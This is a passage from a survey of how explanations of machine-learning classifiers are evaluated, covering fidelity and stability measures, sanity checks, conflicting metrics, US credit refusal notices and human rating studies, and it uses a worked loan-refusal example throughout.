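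The conflict remains when explanations are longer. Shanklin and colleagues describe a procedure from researchers at the bank Wells Fargo, which calculates Shapley values against an approved applicant and names the largest contributors. For a notice with two reasons, it would name the missed payment and high debt. That pair scores higher on comprehensiveness, but the missed payment and short job history score higher on sufficiency because together they reproduce the full 0.9.

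An attribution gives every word a number but has no cutoff for which words belong to the explanation. DeYoung and colleagues therefore removed the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words in turn and averaged the results. They also tested a random ranking for comparison, because deleting half of a text is likely to affect a classifier whichever half it is. On film reviews, average comprehensiveness was 0.187 for LIME, 0.142 for gradients (how fast the score changes as an input changes slightly), 0.129 for attention weights (which some neural networks assign to words as they process them) and 0.058 for the random ranking. Attention weights had the lowest comprehensiveness of the three methods but were the most plausible, meaning that they agreed best with the passages people had marked as evidence.

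### Infidelity

None of the measures so far test the attribution numbers themselves, only the ranking or selection they produce. A missed payment with an attribution of 0.3 would do just as well with 30. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, proposed a measure that treats the attributions as a forecast of how far the score will fall:

infidelity = average of (φ·I − [f(x) − f(x − I)])²

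Here I is a random change that the researcher subtracts from the input x, and φ is the list of attributions. The forecast φ·I is the sum of each attribution times the change in its feature. The part in square brackets is the actual fall in the score. A perfect explanation has an infidelity of 0.

Suppose the random change removes one of the applicant's three problems. The actual falls are 0 for the missed payment, 0 for high debt and 0.2 for short job history. The Shapley values predict 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2, so their infidelity is (0.09 + 0.09 + 0) / 3, or 0.06. An explanation with attributions of 0, 0 and 0.2 would get a perfect 0. An applicant who read it would think neither the missed payment nor the debt had counted.

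The result changes if the researcher also removes problems in combination. With all seven possible removals equally likely, the Shapley values have an infidelity of 0.05 and the other explanation has 0.10. The other explanation does worse because it predicts no fall in the score when both main problems are removed, but the score falls by 0.6.

A related measure, faithfulness correlation, measures only how strongly the forecasts correlate with the actual falls. The researcher has to choose how many features to remove at a time. For this applicant's Shapley values, removing one feature at a time gives a correlation of −1, the worst possible, and removing two at a time gives +1, the best possible. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* removes about 5% of an image's features at a time, but the loan example gives no reason to think that any one choice is right in general.

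Another check is whether the attributions sum to the difference between the actual score and the baseline score. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that some methods always pass because their design guarantees the sum. The check is weak for other methods too, since the applicant's attributions would pass even if they assigned the whole 0.8 to short job history.

### Inputs unlike the training data

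All removal tests assume that the classifier's score changes because information was removed, but the classifier may also react to the unusual input that remains. DeYoung and colleagues report a sufficiency of −0.154 for LIME on yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages. A negative value means that the classifier was more confident with a fraction of the words than with the whole passage. By this measure the result is excellent, but it may mainly reflect how a classifier trained on full passages handles fragments.

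Petsiuk and colleagues noticed this problem when they designed their insertion and deletion curves. If the program adds an oval patch of the original pixels to a plain background, the classifier may label the image a balloon. They started insertion from a blurred image partly to avoid creating sharp edges like those around the patch. For deletion, they replaced pixels with a constant colour, because classifiers are good at filling in small blurred regions from their surroundings.

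The loan example does not have this problem, since every combination of its three features describes a possible applicant. The problem would arise if the classifier also used the date of the last missed payment. Setting "missed payment" to absent would leave a file with the date of an event that never happened, and the training data would contain no examples of how to score such a file.

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how large the effect can be. ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, was 76.68% accurate on ordinary photographs from the ImageNet collection. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each image with a constant colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. New networks trained on images damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. The damaged images therefore still contained most of the information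 needed for classification, and the original network failed on them largely because they looked unfamiliar.

Hooker and colleagues used artificial data to show how removing features without retraining the classifier can mislead an evaluation. Only four of the 16 features carried information about the answer, and the researchers deliberately ranked those four last. Removing the useless features first still made accuracy fall quickly, so the worst possible ranking looked like a good one.

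Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, examined the same problem for deletion and insertion curves, using a ResNet50 and a vision transformer, a newer type of image classifier. They tried 11 ways of replacing pixels, including constant colours, noise, local averages and shuffling. The ranking of explanation methods by deletion changed considerably with the replacement. Rankings by insertion were steadier because, on average, 80% of the insertion score came from images far from anything in the training data, as measured inside the classifier. This is a concern because a heat map then scores well on insertion mostly by making the image recognisable again in a few steps. Deletion starts from the real photograph, and most of its score comes before the image stops resembling the training data.

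Picard and colleagues also prove that the replacement matters even for a linear classifier. Suppose one feature has weight 2 and value 1, and another has weight 1 and value 3. Setting each to zero lowers the score by 2 and 3 respectively, so the second feature should rank first. Adding the same amount of random noise to each changes the score twice as much for the first feature, because the effect depends only on the weights. Multiplying weight by value is the best explanation method under the first kind of removal and reporting the weights alone is best under the second, so a researcher could favour either method by choosing the replacement.

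The problem gets worse when developers optimise explanations for the test. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) deliberately optimised heat maps for the insertion curve and found that black inputs with no content could produce high confidence. The heat maps scored well, but their scores did not establish that the classifier had processed the altered images in the same way as the original.

### Retraining after removal

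Hooker and colleagues address this problem by training a new classifier to handle images with removed pixels. Their method, ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), ranks the pixels of every training and test image with the explanation method under evaluation, replaces the top-ranked share with the average colour, trains a new network on the altered images, and measures its accuracy. Lower accuracy means a better explanation method, because the removed pixels must have held information that the new network could not find elsewhere.

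On the artificial data, ROAR identified the worst possible ranking, because accuracy stayed level until it began removing the informative features. On three collections of photographs, gradients and two popular refinements of them, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, did worse than removing pixels at random. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine 15 noisy copies of a heat map, did far better than random, but the closely related SmoothGrad did not.

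Few developers could use ROAR as a routine check because it requires so much computation. Hooker and colleagues produced 540 altered datasets and trained five networks on each, for a total of 2,700 training runs.

ROAR also tests a different classifier from the one that needs explaining. Suppose the people who had missed a payment were exactly the people with high debt, and a bank's classifier used only the missed payment. If the bank erased missed payments from its files and retrained, the new classifier could refuse the same people because of their debt, with no loss of accuracy. An explanation that had correctly identified the missed payment would then get no credit under ROAR. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge both limits, and recommend measuring accuracy after removing different proportions of the features, so that a sudden drop shows when the last redundant feature has gone. *GANMEX*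 (2020) concludes that ROAR is more informative about the important features of a dataset than about a particular model.

Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found that blurring heat maps before using them can improve ROAR scores without improving the explanations. Blurring cannot add information about the classifier, because the blurring program has access only to the heat map. Yet one kind of blur improved the average score in 76 of 81 comparisons, and another in 74. Some of the improvements were small.

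The shape of the removed area seems to be the reason. Song and colleagues erased half of each image in a set of bird photographs, either as scattered random pixels or as one random rectangle, both chosen without regard to the classifier. Accuracy after retraining was 71% with scattered pixels but only 28% with the rectangle, because a network can fill in scattered gaps more easily than a missing block. Blurring a heat map groups the removed pixels into similar blocks. This may also partly explain the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad. Hooker and colleagues noticed that these two methods seemed to remove whole objects, where other methods removed scattered pixels.

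### Replacements closer to real data

A solution that needs less computation is to keep the original classifier and fill the gaps with something more natural. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) introduced ROAD (RemOve And Debias), which estimates each missing pixel from its surroundings and adds a little noise. This makes it much harder to tell which pixels are original, which matters because a network could otherwise recognise the class from the pattern of gaps, such as a bird from a bird-shaped hole. In tests of eight attribution methods on small images, the results with and without retraining agreed well enough for the paper to drop the retraining step. ROAD therefore needs far less computation than ROAR, but it also favours blurred heat maps. The two kinds of blur improved its scores in 76 and 78 of Song and colleagues' 81 comparisons.

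Image generators can produce even more realistic fillings, but these may put back the evidence that the test was meant to remove. Picard and colleagues give the example of a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. A correct heat map highlights the snow. When that snow is removed, the generator fills the gap with more snow to match the rest of the picture. The score hardly changes, so the test would mark down a correct explanation. A heat map that wrongly highlighted the dog would lead the generator to replace the dog with snow, adding to the evidence for "husky".

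Among the existing replacements that Picard and colleagues tested, those that removed more information also produced stranger images. They propose computing an image for each classifier that leaves the inputs to its final layer at zero, and taking the replacement pixels from that image. This gave a better balance between removing information and avoiding strange images than the other replacements did. However, it requires an extra optimisation for every classifier, which may not find the best image. The resulting images also vary greatly between classifiers, so there is probably no single image that would suit them all.

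### A recent comparison on tabular data

Banks and hospitals mostly hold their data in tables, where a feature is a column instead of a pixel. Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, compared explanation methods on 32 such datasets. They trained logistic regression (a simple linear model) and two types of tree ensemble (random forests and XGBoost) on each dataset. They then explained individual cases with LIME, a version of SHAP, and feature ablation, which replaces one feature at a time with its average and reports the change in the score.

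In one of their fidelity tests, Pereira and colleagues perturbed features and scored how well the changes in the prediction matched the attributions, on a scale from −1 to 1. For classifiers of middling accuracy, and cases that all three classifiers got right, feature ablation averaged 0.91, SHAP 0.45 and LIME 0.20. They suspect that feature ablation scored so high because it works in much the same way as the measure. The loan example supports this explanation. Feature ablation with "absent" as the replacement would give the applicant with all three problems attributions of 0, 0 and 0.2. Those same attributions had a perfect infidelity of 0, even though they gave no weight to the missed payment or the debt. LIME's low score may be partly due to its settings, since LIME depends on how large a neighbourhood the developer chooses around each case.

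Their other fidelity measure removes features in order of importance, as the deletion test does. On the same cases, it gave 0.49 for feature ablation and 0.50 for both SHAP and LIME, where lower is better. A developer would have a strong reason to choose feature ablation under the first measure, but almost no reason to prefer any of the three under the second.

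## Stability tests, planted answers and disagreement among measures

Both fidelity measures that Pereira and colleagues used depend on altering features, which can confuse the classifier. Researchers have therefore devised other checks on explanations, and have also begun to test the fidelity measures themselves.

### Stability

Stability is how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, measure it by dividing the change in the explanation by the change in the input:

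instability at x = largest value of ‖E(x) − E(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖ for any x′ close to x

Here E(x) is the list of attributions for the input x, and the double bars stand for the square root of the sum of squares. The formula takes the largest value in the neighbourhood, so it describes the worst case. A lower ratio means a more stable explanation. No particular value counts as good, so Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola use the ratio only to compare methods.

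A yes-or-no feature can't change slightly, so for such data they compare each case with the most similar real cases. Suppose the bank compares the loan applicant who has all three problems with an otherwise identical applicant without high debt. Both score 0.9. The Shapley values are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2 for the first applicant and 0.6, 0 and 0.2 for the second. The explanation changes by √0.18, or about 0.42, and the input changes by 1, so the ratio is about 0.42. Both explanations are correct Shapley calculations, so some instability is legitimate.

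Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola argue that valid explanations should be roughly the same for very similar cases, partly because people may want to use the explanation of one case to predict the others. Popular methods often failed this test. LIME and SHAP gave stable explanations of a linear classifier, but their explanations of a small neural network varied considerably between neighbouring inputs. In another test, a barely visible change to a photograph of a bull mastiff moved the classifier's probability from 0.7308 to 0.7307, but the gradient heat map looked very different. Methods that alter the input, such as LIME, were generally less stable than gradient-based methods.

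A bank could achieve perfect stability by sending every refused applicant the same attributions. The change in the explanation and the ratio would always be 0, but the applicants would learn nothing about their own cases. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, similarly note that a heat map with the same value for every pixel satisfies several of the mathematical requirements proposed for explanations.

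Developers can also improve stability by averaging. SmoothGrad averages the heat maps of many noisy copies of an input. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves an upper limit on the instability ratio for SmoothGrad and for a variant of LIME. The limit is the classifier's steepest gradient divided by twice the standard deviation of the noise, so doubling the noise halves the limit. Adding noise doesn't change the classifier, but the explanation then describes the classifier's average behaviour over a wider area, which may make the explanation less accurate about the original input.

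Another option is to train the classifier for stable explanations. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola did this in a companion paper, *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (2018), using networks that produce their own explanations. They found a trade-off between stability and accuracy.

It is less clear whether an explanation should be stable when the classifier itself is unstable. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola give the example of an image classifier that relies partly on background noise. They think an explanation meant for debugging should probably include the noise, while one meant to help people understand the subject matter should leave it out. Leaving it out makes the explanation more stable but less faithful, because it omits something the classifier uses.

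Pereira and colleagues measured stability by making 20 slightly altered copies of each case and recording both the average and the largest change in the explanation. The largest change matters because a small average can hide one copy with a very different explanation. Across all their measures, explanation quality seemed to depend mainly on the dataset's complexity and the distribution of its features, so a stability score from someone else's data may not hold for a developer's own.

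### Explanations that hide discrimination

The owner of a classifier may want its explanations to mislead. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) imagined a company that wants to use a discriminatory classifier but must first let regulators examine it. LIME and SHAP both run the classifier on artificially altered inputs, which usually look quite different from real records. Slack and colleagues built classifiers that could detect this difference and used a harmless feature for the artificial inputs, while deciding real cases by race or gender alone.

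They tried this on data about rearrest, violent crime and credit. The explanations usually ranked the harmless feature first, while the classifier still discriminated in real cases. LIME was easier to fool than SHAP, whose attributions must add up to a fixed total and so tend to spread over several features. A fidelity measure based on removing features might not have exposed the deception, because it also runs the classifier on altered inputs. If the classifier classed those inputs as artificial, the false explanation could even have scored well.

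Later researchers looked for defences. *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (2022) focused on auditors who can run a classifier but can't inspect its internals. In *SHLIME* (2025), Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues repeated the rearrest experiment with nearly identical results, then tried multiplying LIME's number for each feature by SHAP's. The deception's success depends on how accurately the classifier recognises artificial inputs, which they measured with the F1 score (1 is perfect). LIME failed abruptly at about 0.75, while SHAP began to fail at about 0.5, but more gradually. The combination began to fail at about the same score as LIME, but gradually.

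This is only a partial defence. Chauhan and colleagues tested the combination against deceptions designed for LIME or SHAP separately, and an attacker who knew about the combination could design a new deception to defeat it. They also did not test how well the combined numbers explain ordinary classifiers.

### Randomised classifiers

An explanation method that describes a classifier should give different results for a very different classifier. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, based two tests on this idea. In the first, they replaced a trained image network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and recomputed the heat map at each stage. In the second, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. This network did no better than chance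 on new images. If a heat map of a CT scan stayed the same when the network was trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, it could not have explained how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

Gradients passed both tests, as did GradCAM, which uses one of the network's last layers to find the regions of the image that raised the score. Guided backpropagation failed because its heat maps hardly changed even when all the weights were random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines the shapes in a picture without using a classifier.

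Integrated gradients had a mixed result. After the weights in many layers were randomized, the outline of a bird remained visible, and the ranking of pixels by the size of their attributions stayed similar. But the signs of the attributions changed, and with signs included, the rank correlation between the original and new maps fell to about zero. A person comparing the maps by eye could easily have missed the change in signs.

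The tests can rule out a method, but passing them is weak evidence for it, because a program that produced a new map of random numbers for each classifier would also pass.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the failures may be partly due to the choice of images. In a picture of a handwritten digit, the digit is the only object, so a trained network and a random one may both respond mainly to it. Correct heat maps for the two could therefore look alike.

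Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks for which the maps ought to differ. In one, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted the espresso for the trained network, but both photographs for two comparison networks without this training. It also passed the test on altered digits. Yona and Greenfeld agree that nobody should use a method that ignores the classifier, but conclude that the test may be too weak to choose between existing methods.

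Their results show that guided backpropagation can respond to what a network has learned. They are less reassuring for someone applying the method to an ordinary photograph of a single object. If the heat map would look the same for an untrained network, it can't show what the trained one has learned, whatever the reason for the similarity.

### Planted answers

Yona and Greenfeld knew which heat maps were correct because they had decided what would determine the label. Other researchers plant an answer in existing data. For *M4*, a benchmark for fidelity measures, Li, Du and colleagues (2023) painted patches on some photographs, changed the labels of those images, and trained networks on the result. A good explanation should then highlight the patch. For one network, GradCAM, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad all scored at least 0.998 out of 1, while random heat maps scored about 0.08.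 The test clearly separated the three methods from random heat maps but gave almost no reason to prefer one method to another.

The main objection is that the classifier may not use the planted feature. Suppose a developer invents loan records in which only missed payments lead to refusal, but nearly everyone with a missed payment also has high debt. A classifier trained on these records might learn to use debt instead. An explanation that named debt would then be correct, but the developer would mark it wrong.

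Researchers can reduce this risk by designing a task that no classifier can do well without the planted feature and checking the classifier's accuracy. In one of Yona and Greenfeld's tasks, networks identified a shape added to a picture of a digit with 99% accuracy. The network for the paired photographs was only about 77% accurate. Guessing among the five possible labels would be right 20% of the time, so the network had clearly learned to use the right photograph, but it may not have done so every time.

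Even a classifier with perfect accuracy could be recognising a painted patch from just one corner. A heat map that correctly highlighted only that corner would score lower for missing the rest of the patch.

Results from planted tasks may also not carry over to real ones. Tomsett and colleagues tried generating images by fixed rules so that they would know the correct heat maps. This worked only with very simple models, and the results were a poor guide to what they later found with more complex models and data.

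### Testing the measures

Tomsett and colleagues could not check directly whether fidelity measures are valid, meaning that they measure what they are supposed to, because correct heat maps are rarely available. They borrowed an idea from psychological testing, where a test must be reliable, meaning that it gives consistent results, in order to be valid, although reliability alone does not make it valid. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) later adopted two of their reliability tests.

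Tomsett and colleagues used one network, which sorted small photographs into ten classes with 86% accuracy. They produced heat maps for 10,000 images with four explanation methods and an edge detector. They applied the deletion test in the usual order, most relevant pixels first, and in reverse, where a good explanation should make the score fall slowly. For a third measure, they replaced single pixels and correlated the changes in the score with the attributions.

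They then checked whether each measure ranked the explanation methods in the same order from image to image. Their statistic, Krippendorff's alpha, is 1 minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. A value of 1 means the same ranking for every image, and 0 means the rankings are no more consistent than chance. Researchers often consider values below 0.65 unreliable. The highest value was 0.48, for the usual deletion test, partly because that test consistently ranked the edge detector low. Without the edge detector it was 0.37, and replacing the deleted pixels with random colours instead of the average colour lowered it to 0.13.

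This inconsistency may arise because one method really is better for some images and another for others. Even so, a developer who chooses the method with the best average can't expect it to give the best explanation of a particular image.

The reverse deletion test had a more serious problem, because it gave its best score to the edge detector. A measure of fidelity should not do this, since an edge detector makes its heat map without using the classifier. Edge detectors assign low relevance to large areas of uniform colour, and replacing these areas with the average colour removes little useful information, so the classifier's score falls slowly.

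The two deletion orders also disagreed about individual images. For SHAP, the falls in score under the two orders had a correlation of 0.77. A large fall is good in the usual test and bad in the reverse one, so explanations that did well on one test tended to do badly on the other. Perhaps the classifier's score for some images falls easily whichever pixels are deleted first. Because Tomsett and colleagues tested only one network on one task, they present their results as an illustration of what can go wrong.

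Li and colleagues compared five measures across many combinations of network and explanation method: the usual deletion test, the gap between the two deletion curves, infidelity, the painted-patch test, and a consensus score that compares an explanation with the average explanation for several networks. The gap, infidelity and the consensus score agreed moderately with one another. The gap and the consensus score had a correlation of 0.58. Lower infidelity is better, so its negative correlations with the gap (−0.44) and the consensus score (−0.59) also count as agreement. The usual deletion test and the painted-patch test agreed much less with these three measures. The correlation between the usual deletion test and the gap was only 0.29, even though the gap is calculated partly from that test.

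However, a high consensus score is weak evidence of fidelity. An edge detector would get a perfect score because it draws the same map for every network. A correct explanation of a network with an unusual flaw would score badly because the other networks would not share it.

A larger benchmark, *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, applied 20 measures to 17 explanation methods in 7,560 combinations. It also found a high risk that conflicting measures will produce unreliable rankings.

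### Opposite rankings

Shanklin and colleagues define two measures as conflicting if, for at least one classifier score and one input, they rank some pair of explanations in opposite orders, without ties. A single case is enough, so the definition does not cover how often measures conflict in practice.

Infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can provably all conflict with one another. In one example, a classifier gives an input with four features a score of 20. Removing one feature lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 or 1, depending on the feature. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness use only the two features with the highest attributions.

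| Attributions of features 1 to 4 | Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each measure ranks a different explanation best. The first row gives the exact effect of removing each feature alone, so its infidelity is 0. But features 1 and 2 alone produce a score of only 1, which is the worst sufficiency. The classifier is fairly ordinary, since adding a feature never lowers its score.

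To show where such conflicts come from, Shanklin and colleagues split each measure into the comparisons it makes, the rule for scoring each comparison, and the way it combines the scores. They do this for eight measures, including these five:

| Measure | Input compared with the original | Scoring rule | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | The input after a random change | Squared gap between the forecast and actual fall in score | Average |
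| Faithfulness correlation | The input with a random set of features replaced | Forecast and actual fall, kept as a pair | Correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | The input without the selected features | Fall in score | One comparison only |
| Deletion test | The input with more and more top features removed | Fall in score | Average |
| Sufficiency | The selected features alone | How much of the score remains | One comparison only |

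Comprehensiveness and the deletion test use the same scoring rule but make different comparisons. Infidelity tests a different claim, that the attributions predict how the score will change. The scheme does not cover ROAR, which trains new classifiers instead of comparing how one fixed classifier scores different inputs.

### Credit refusal notices

Shanklin and colleagues argue that a measure needs a justification from the setting where people will use the explanation. They examine the notices that US lenders must send when they refuse credit. The rules don't prescribe one method for choosing the principal reasons for a refusal. The consumer finance regulator withdrew its guidance on notices for complex algorithms in 2025, but the legal duty to send accurate notices remains.

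The Wells Fargo procedure picks reasons by their Shapley values and lets the lender choose the approved applicant used as the reference. The researchers' example uses a strong applicant, at the 75th percentile on each factor. Shanklin and colleagues think someone just above the approval threshold is a better choice, because the notice should show where the rejected applicant fell short. One example in the official interpretation of the rules likewise uses the average of applicants at or slightly above the passing score.

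This setting is less useful when factors interact. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and heavy use of available credit together add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything without the other. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley calculation splits the 4 equally, giving each factor 2, so the two reasons on the notice are late payments and inquiries. But an applicant who fixed only the short history, or only the heavy credit use, would take the full 4 off the score, compared with 3 for fixing the late payments and 2.5 for the inquiries. If the lender had recorded the applicant's credit use incorrectly, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

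Choosing reasons by the effect of changing one factor at a time would fix this example but fail in others. For the loan applicant with all three problems, a notice based on single changes would mention neither the missed payment nor the high debt. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the purposes of the notice support a reference close to the approval threshold but don't determine how to treat interactions between factors.

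### Faulty measures or an open requirement

The measures may disagree because they measure the same quantity badly, or because "fidelity" is too vague a requirement to have a single correct measure. Shanklin and colleagues favour the second view. An attribution of 0.3 could be a prediction of what happens when the feature changes, or only a sign that the feature matters more than one scored 0.2. A list of reasons could mean that the decision depended on them or that they were enough to cause it. Researchers can't test whether an explanation is accurate until they decide what the explanation is supposed to mean.

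The invented loan classifier supports this view. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency ranked different reasons higher for the same refusal. The formula was fully known, the scores were exact and every altered input described a possible applicant, so more careful measurement could not have removed the conflict.

But this can't excuse every strange result. A test that gives its best score to an edge detector is faulty under any reasonable definition of fidelity. So is one that rewards a heat map for being blurred, as Song and colleagues found ROAR does. Other disagreements could be either measurement errors or the result of testing different things about the classifier. For example, changing the colour that replaces deleted pixels altered the rankings in Tomsett and colleagues' tests. Shanklin and colleagues accept that the choice of replacement can cause either kind of disagreement.

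The two causes need different remedies. Developers can look for faulty measures by trying them on explanations they know are worthless, such as constant maps, random maps and edge detectors. If a measure gives these low scores, developers still have to decide whether it tests the claim their explanation is supposed to make.

Researchers who average the measures still have to make this decision. Li and colleagues put their five measures on a common scale and added them up to rank explanation methods. If all five were noisy measurements of one quantity, the errors would partly cancel out. But if they test different claims, the total gives every claim equal weight, and a bank writing refusal notices may have good reason to care about only one.

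## Asking people what they think of an explanation

The explanation in a loan refusal notice could match the bank's classifier by every measure of fidelity and still confuse the applicant. The easiest way to find out whether an explanation makes sense to people is to ask them. Researchers can have people choose between explanations, rate them, or mark the evidence they would have used themselves. However, several experiments have found that people can like an explanation but learn little from it.

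### Choosing between explanations

When people must choose between two explanations at a time, each explanation's score is the share of comparisons it wins. Mohseni and Ragan (2018), in *A Human-Grounded Evaluation Benchmark for Local Explanations of Machine Learning*, consider this a clear way to compare methods. But the result applies only to the explanations shown, and they expect people to pick the one that best matches their own logic and background knowledge.

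Suppose the bank shows 100 people two explanations for refusing the applicant with all three problems. One gives the Shapley values of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2, and the other attributes the whole 0.8 to the missed payment. If 70 people prefer the second, the bank learns that people like a single clear reason. It can't learn from the vote that this explanation wrongly leaves out the debt, because the voters have no access to the classifier. An explanation can also win the vote even if both are bad.

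### Rating scales

*Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) includes a satisfaction scale with eight statements about an explanation, such as that it "seems complete" or is "useful to my goals". Users rate each statement from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly), for a total between 8 and 40. Hoffman and colleagues define satisfaction as the degree to which users feel that they understand the system, so users who have completely misunderstood it can still be satisfied.

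To check the scale, they asked 35 practitioners whether each statement was essential, useful or unnecessary, and dropped one that many found confusing. Eight volunteers then rated good and deliberately bad explanations of familiar technology, such as cruise control. The good ones scored higher on average, but the difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The bad explanations were sparse and contained irrelevant details and mistakes, so the trial doesn't show whether the scale can detect an explanation that is clear and detailed but wrong.

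Their trust scale also has eight statements. Agreeing with "I am wary of the [tool]" indicates distrust, so a researcher should reverse the score for that answer before adding it to the others. Another statement is that the user can count on the tool "to be correct all the time". Anyone who understands an imperfect classifier should disagree, so a good explanation could lower the trust score. *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2021) similarly holds that an explanation should raise trust only where trust is justified. Hoffman and colleagues recommend asking about trust repeatedly during a study, because one surprising mistake can change a user's mind.

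*Measuring the Quality of Explanations* (Holzinger, Carrington and Müller, 2019) proposed the System Causability Scale to measure how well an explanation helps a user understand causes. Its ten statements include "I found the explanations helped me to understand causality" and "I did not find inconsistencies between explanations". Users again answer from 1 to 5, and the score is the sum of the answers divided by 50. In the paper's only example, a doctor rating a tool that estimates the risk of heart disease gave six 5s, one 4 and three 3s, which add up to 43, for a score of 0.86.

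Someone who strongly disagrees with every statement gets a score of 0.2, and someone who is neutral throughout gets 0.6, so the score should not be read as a percentage. Holzinger and colleagues also warn that the answers have an order but not necessarily equal steps between them, so adding them up may not be legitimate. The total also combines different subjects. One statement is about whether the data include all the relevant causes, and another is about whether the explanations arrived promptly, so a bank could raise its score by making its website faster without improving the explanations themselves.

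Changes to the list of statements make scores harder to compare. *Quality of explanation of xAI from the prespective of Italian end-users* (2025) describes an Italian version, for which a panel of experts led the researchers to remove the statement that most people would learn to understand the explanations very quickly. The researchers also reworded three other statements. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), lay people who received explanations agreed more that the explanations helped them understand causality, but the differences between groups were small. Experts' answers were similar to those of lay people who had received no explanation of the model.

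Asking more questions may add little information. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) analysed ratings for 30 scenarios and found that ratings of trust, completeness, feasibility and consistency all rose and fell with overall satisfaction. Perhaps some explanations were better in every respect, or a good general impression raised all the ratings. The question about complexity was more informative. Its scale ran from "too simple" to "too complex", with the ideal in the middle, so a developer can tell from the answers which way to change the explanation.

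### Evidence that people mark themselves

Mohseni and Ragan also had people create a standard for comparison before seeing any explanation. Ten people looked at 100 photographs on a tablet and outlined the area most important for recognising the object. The researchers combined these outlines into a weighted map for each photograph and compared the maps with LIME's explanations of an image classifier. Precision, the share of LIME's highlighted area that people had also marked, was 0.39. Recall, the share of the marked area that LIME had highlighted, was 0.58. Researchers can reuse the outlines to test any number of explanation methods, whereas a forced choice requires new votes for every new pair.

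Mohseni and Ragan attribute the low precision to LIME highlighting irrelevant parts of the images. But people marked what they would need to recognise a cat, and the classifier may have used something else in the picture. This comparison measures plausibility, or how closely an explanation resembles the reasons people would give.

Plausibility and fidelity can be completely opposed. Suppose loan officers mark missed payments and high debt as the relevant facts in each file, but the bank's classifier refuses people because of their postcode. A truthful explanation that named the postcode would have a precision and recall of 0, while a false one that named the missed payments and debt would score 1 on both. DeYoung and colleagues found a similar conflict in real tests of attention weights.

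Human marks are more useful once other tests have shown that an explanation is accurate. If the explanation then agrees poorly with the marks, this suggests that the classifier relies on evidence people would consider irrelevant, like the message headers in the newsgroup posts, and a developer can investigate why.

Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, found that participants significantly underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made less sense to people, regardless of the accuracy they had observed. Truthful explanations could therefore reduce trust in an accurate classifier that works in an unusual way.

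### Placebo explanations

Sokol and Vogt (2024), in *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?*, warn that an explanation can persuade people they understand a classifier when they do not. Researchers can test for this with placebo explanations, which convey no information. The idea goes back to a 1978 experiment in which a researcher asked to go first at a library photocopier. When the request was small, 60% of people agreed if they heard no reason, 94% if the researcher claimed to be in a rush, and 93% if the researcher claimed to have to make copies, which added no information to the request.

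Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, adapted the experiment to an app that recommended meals. Thirty people used it to plan a diet for an imaginary mother who disliked salad. Ten received no explanations and ten received placebo explanations, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm." The other ten read that the algorithm used the details to calculate calories and nutritional values.

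| Number out of 10 who | No explanation | Placebo | Real explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| Agreed that they felt they had understood the processing and results | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| Chose the recommended salad | 0 | 4 | 4 |

More people felt they understood the app after placebo explanations than after real ones, although only the real ones led anyone to strongly agree that they understood it. The groups were too small for firm conclusions, and all the participants had IT backgrounds. The app was a mock-up with no working algorithm, so the study could not test whether anyone's trust was justified.

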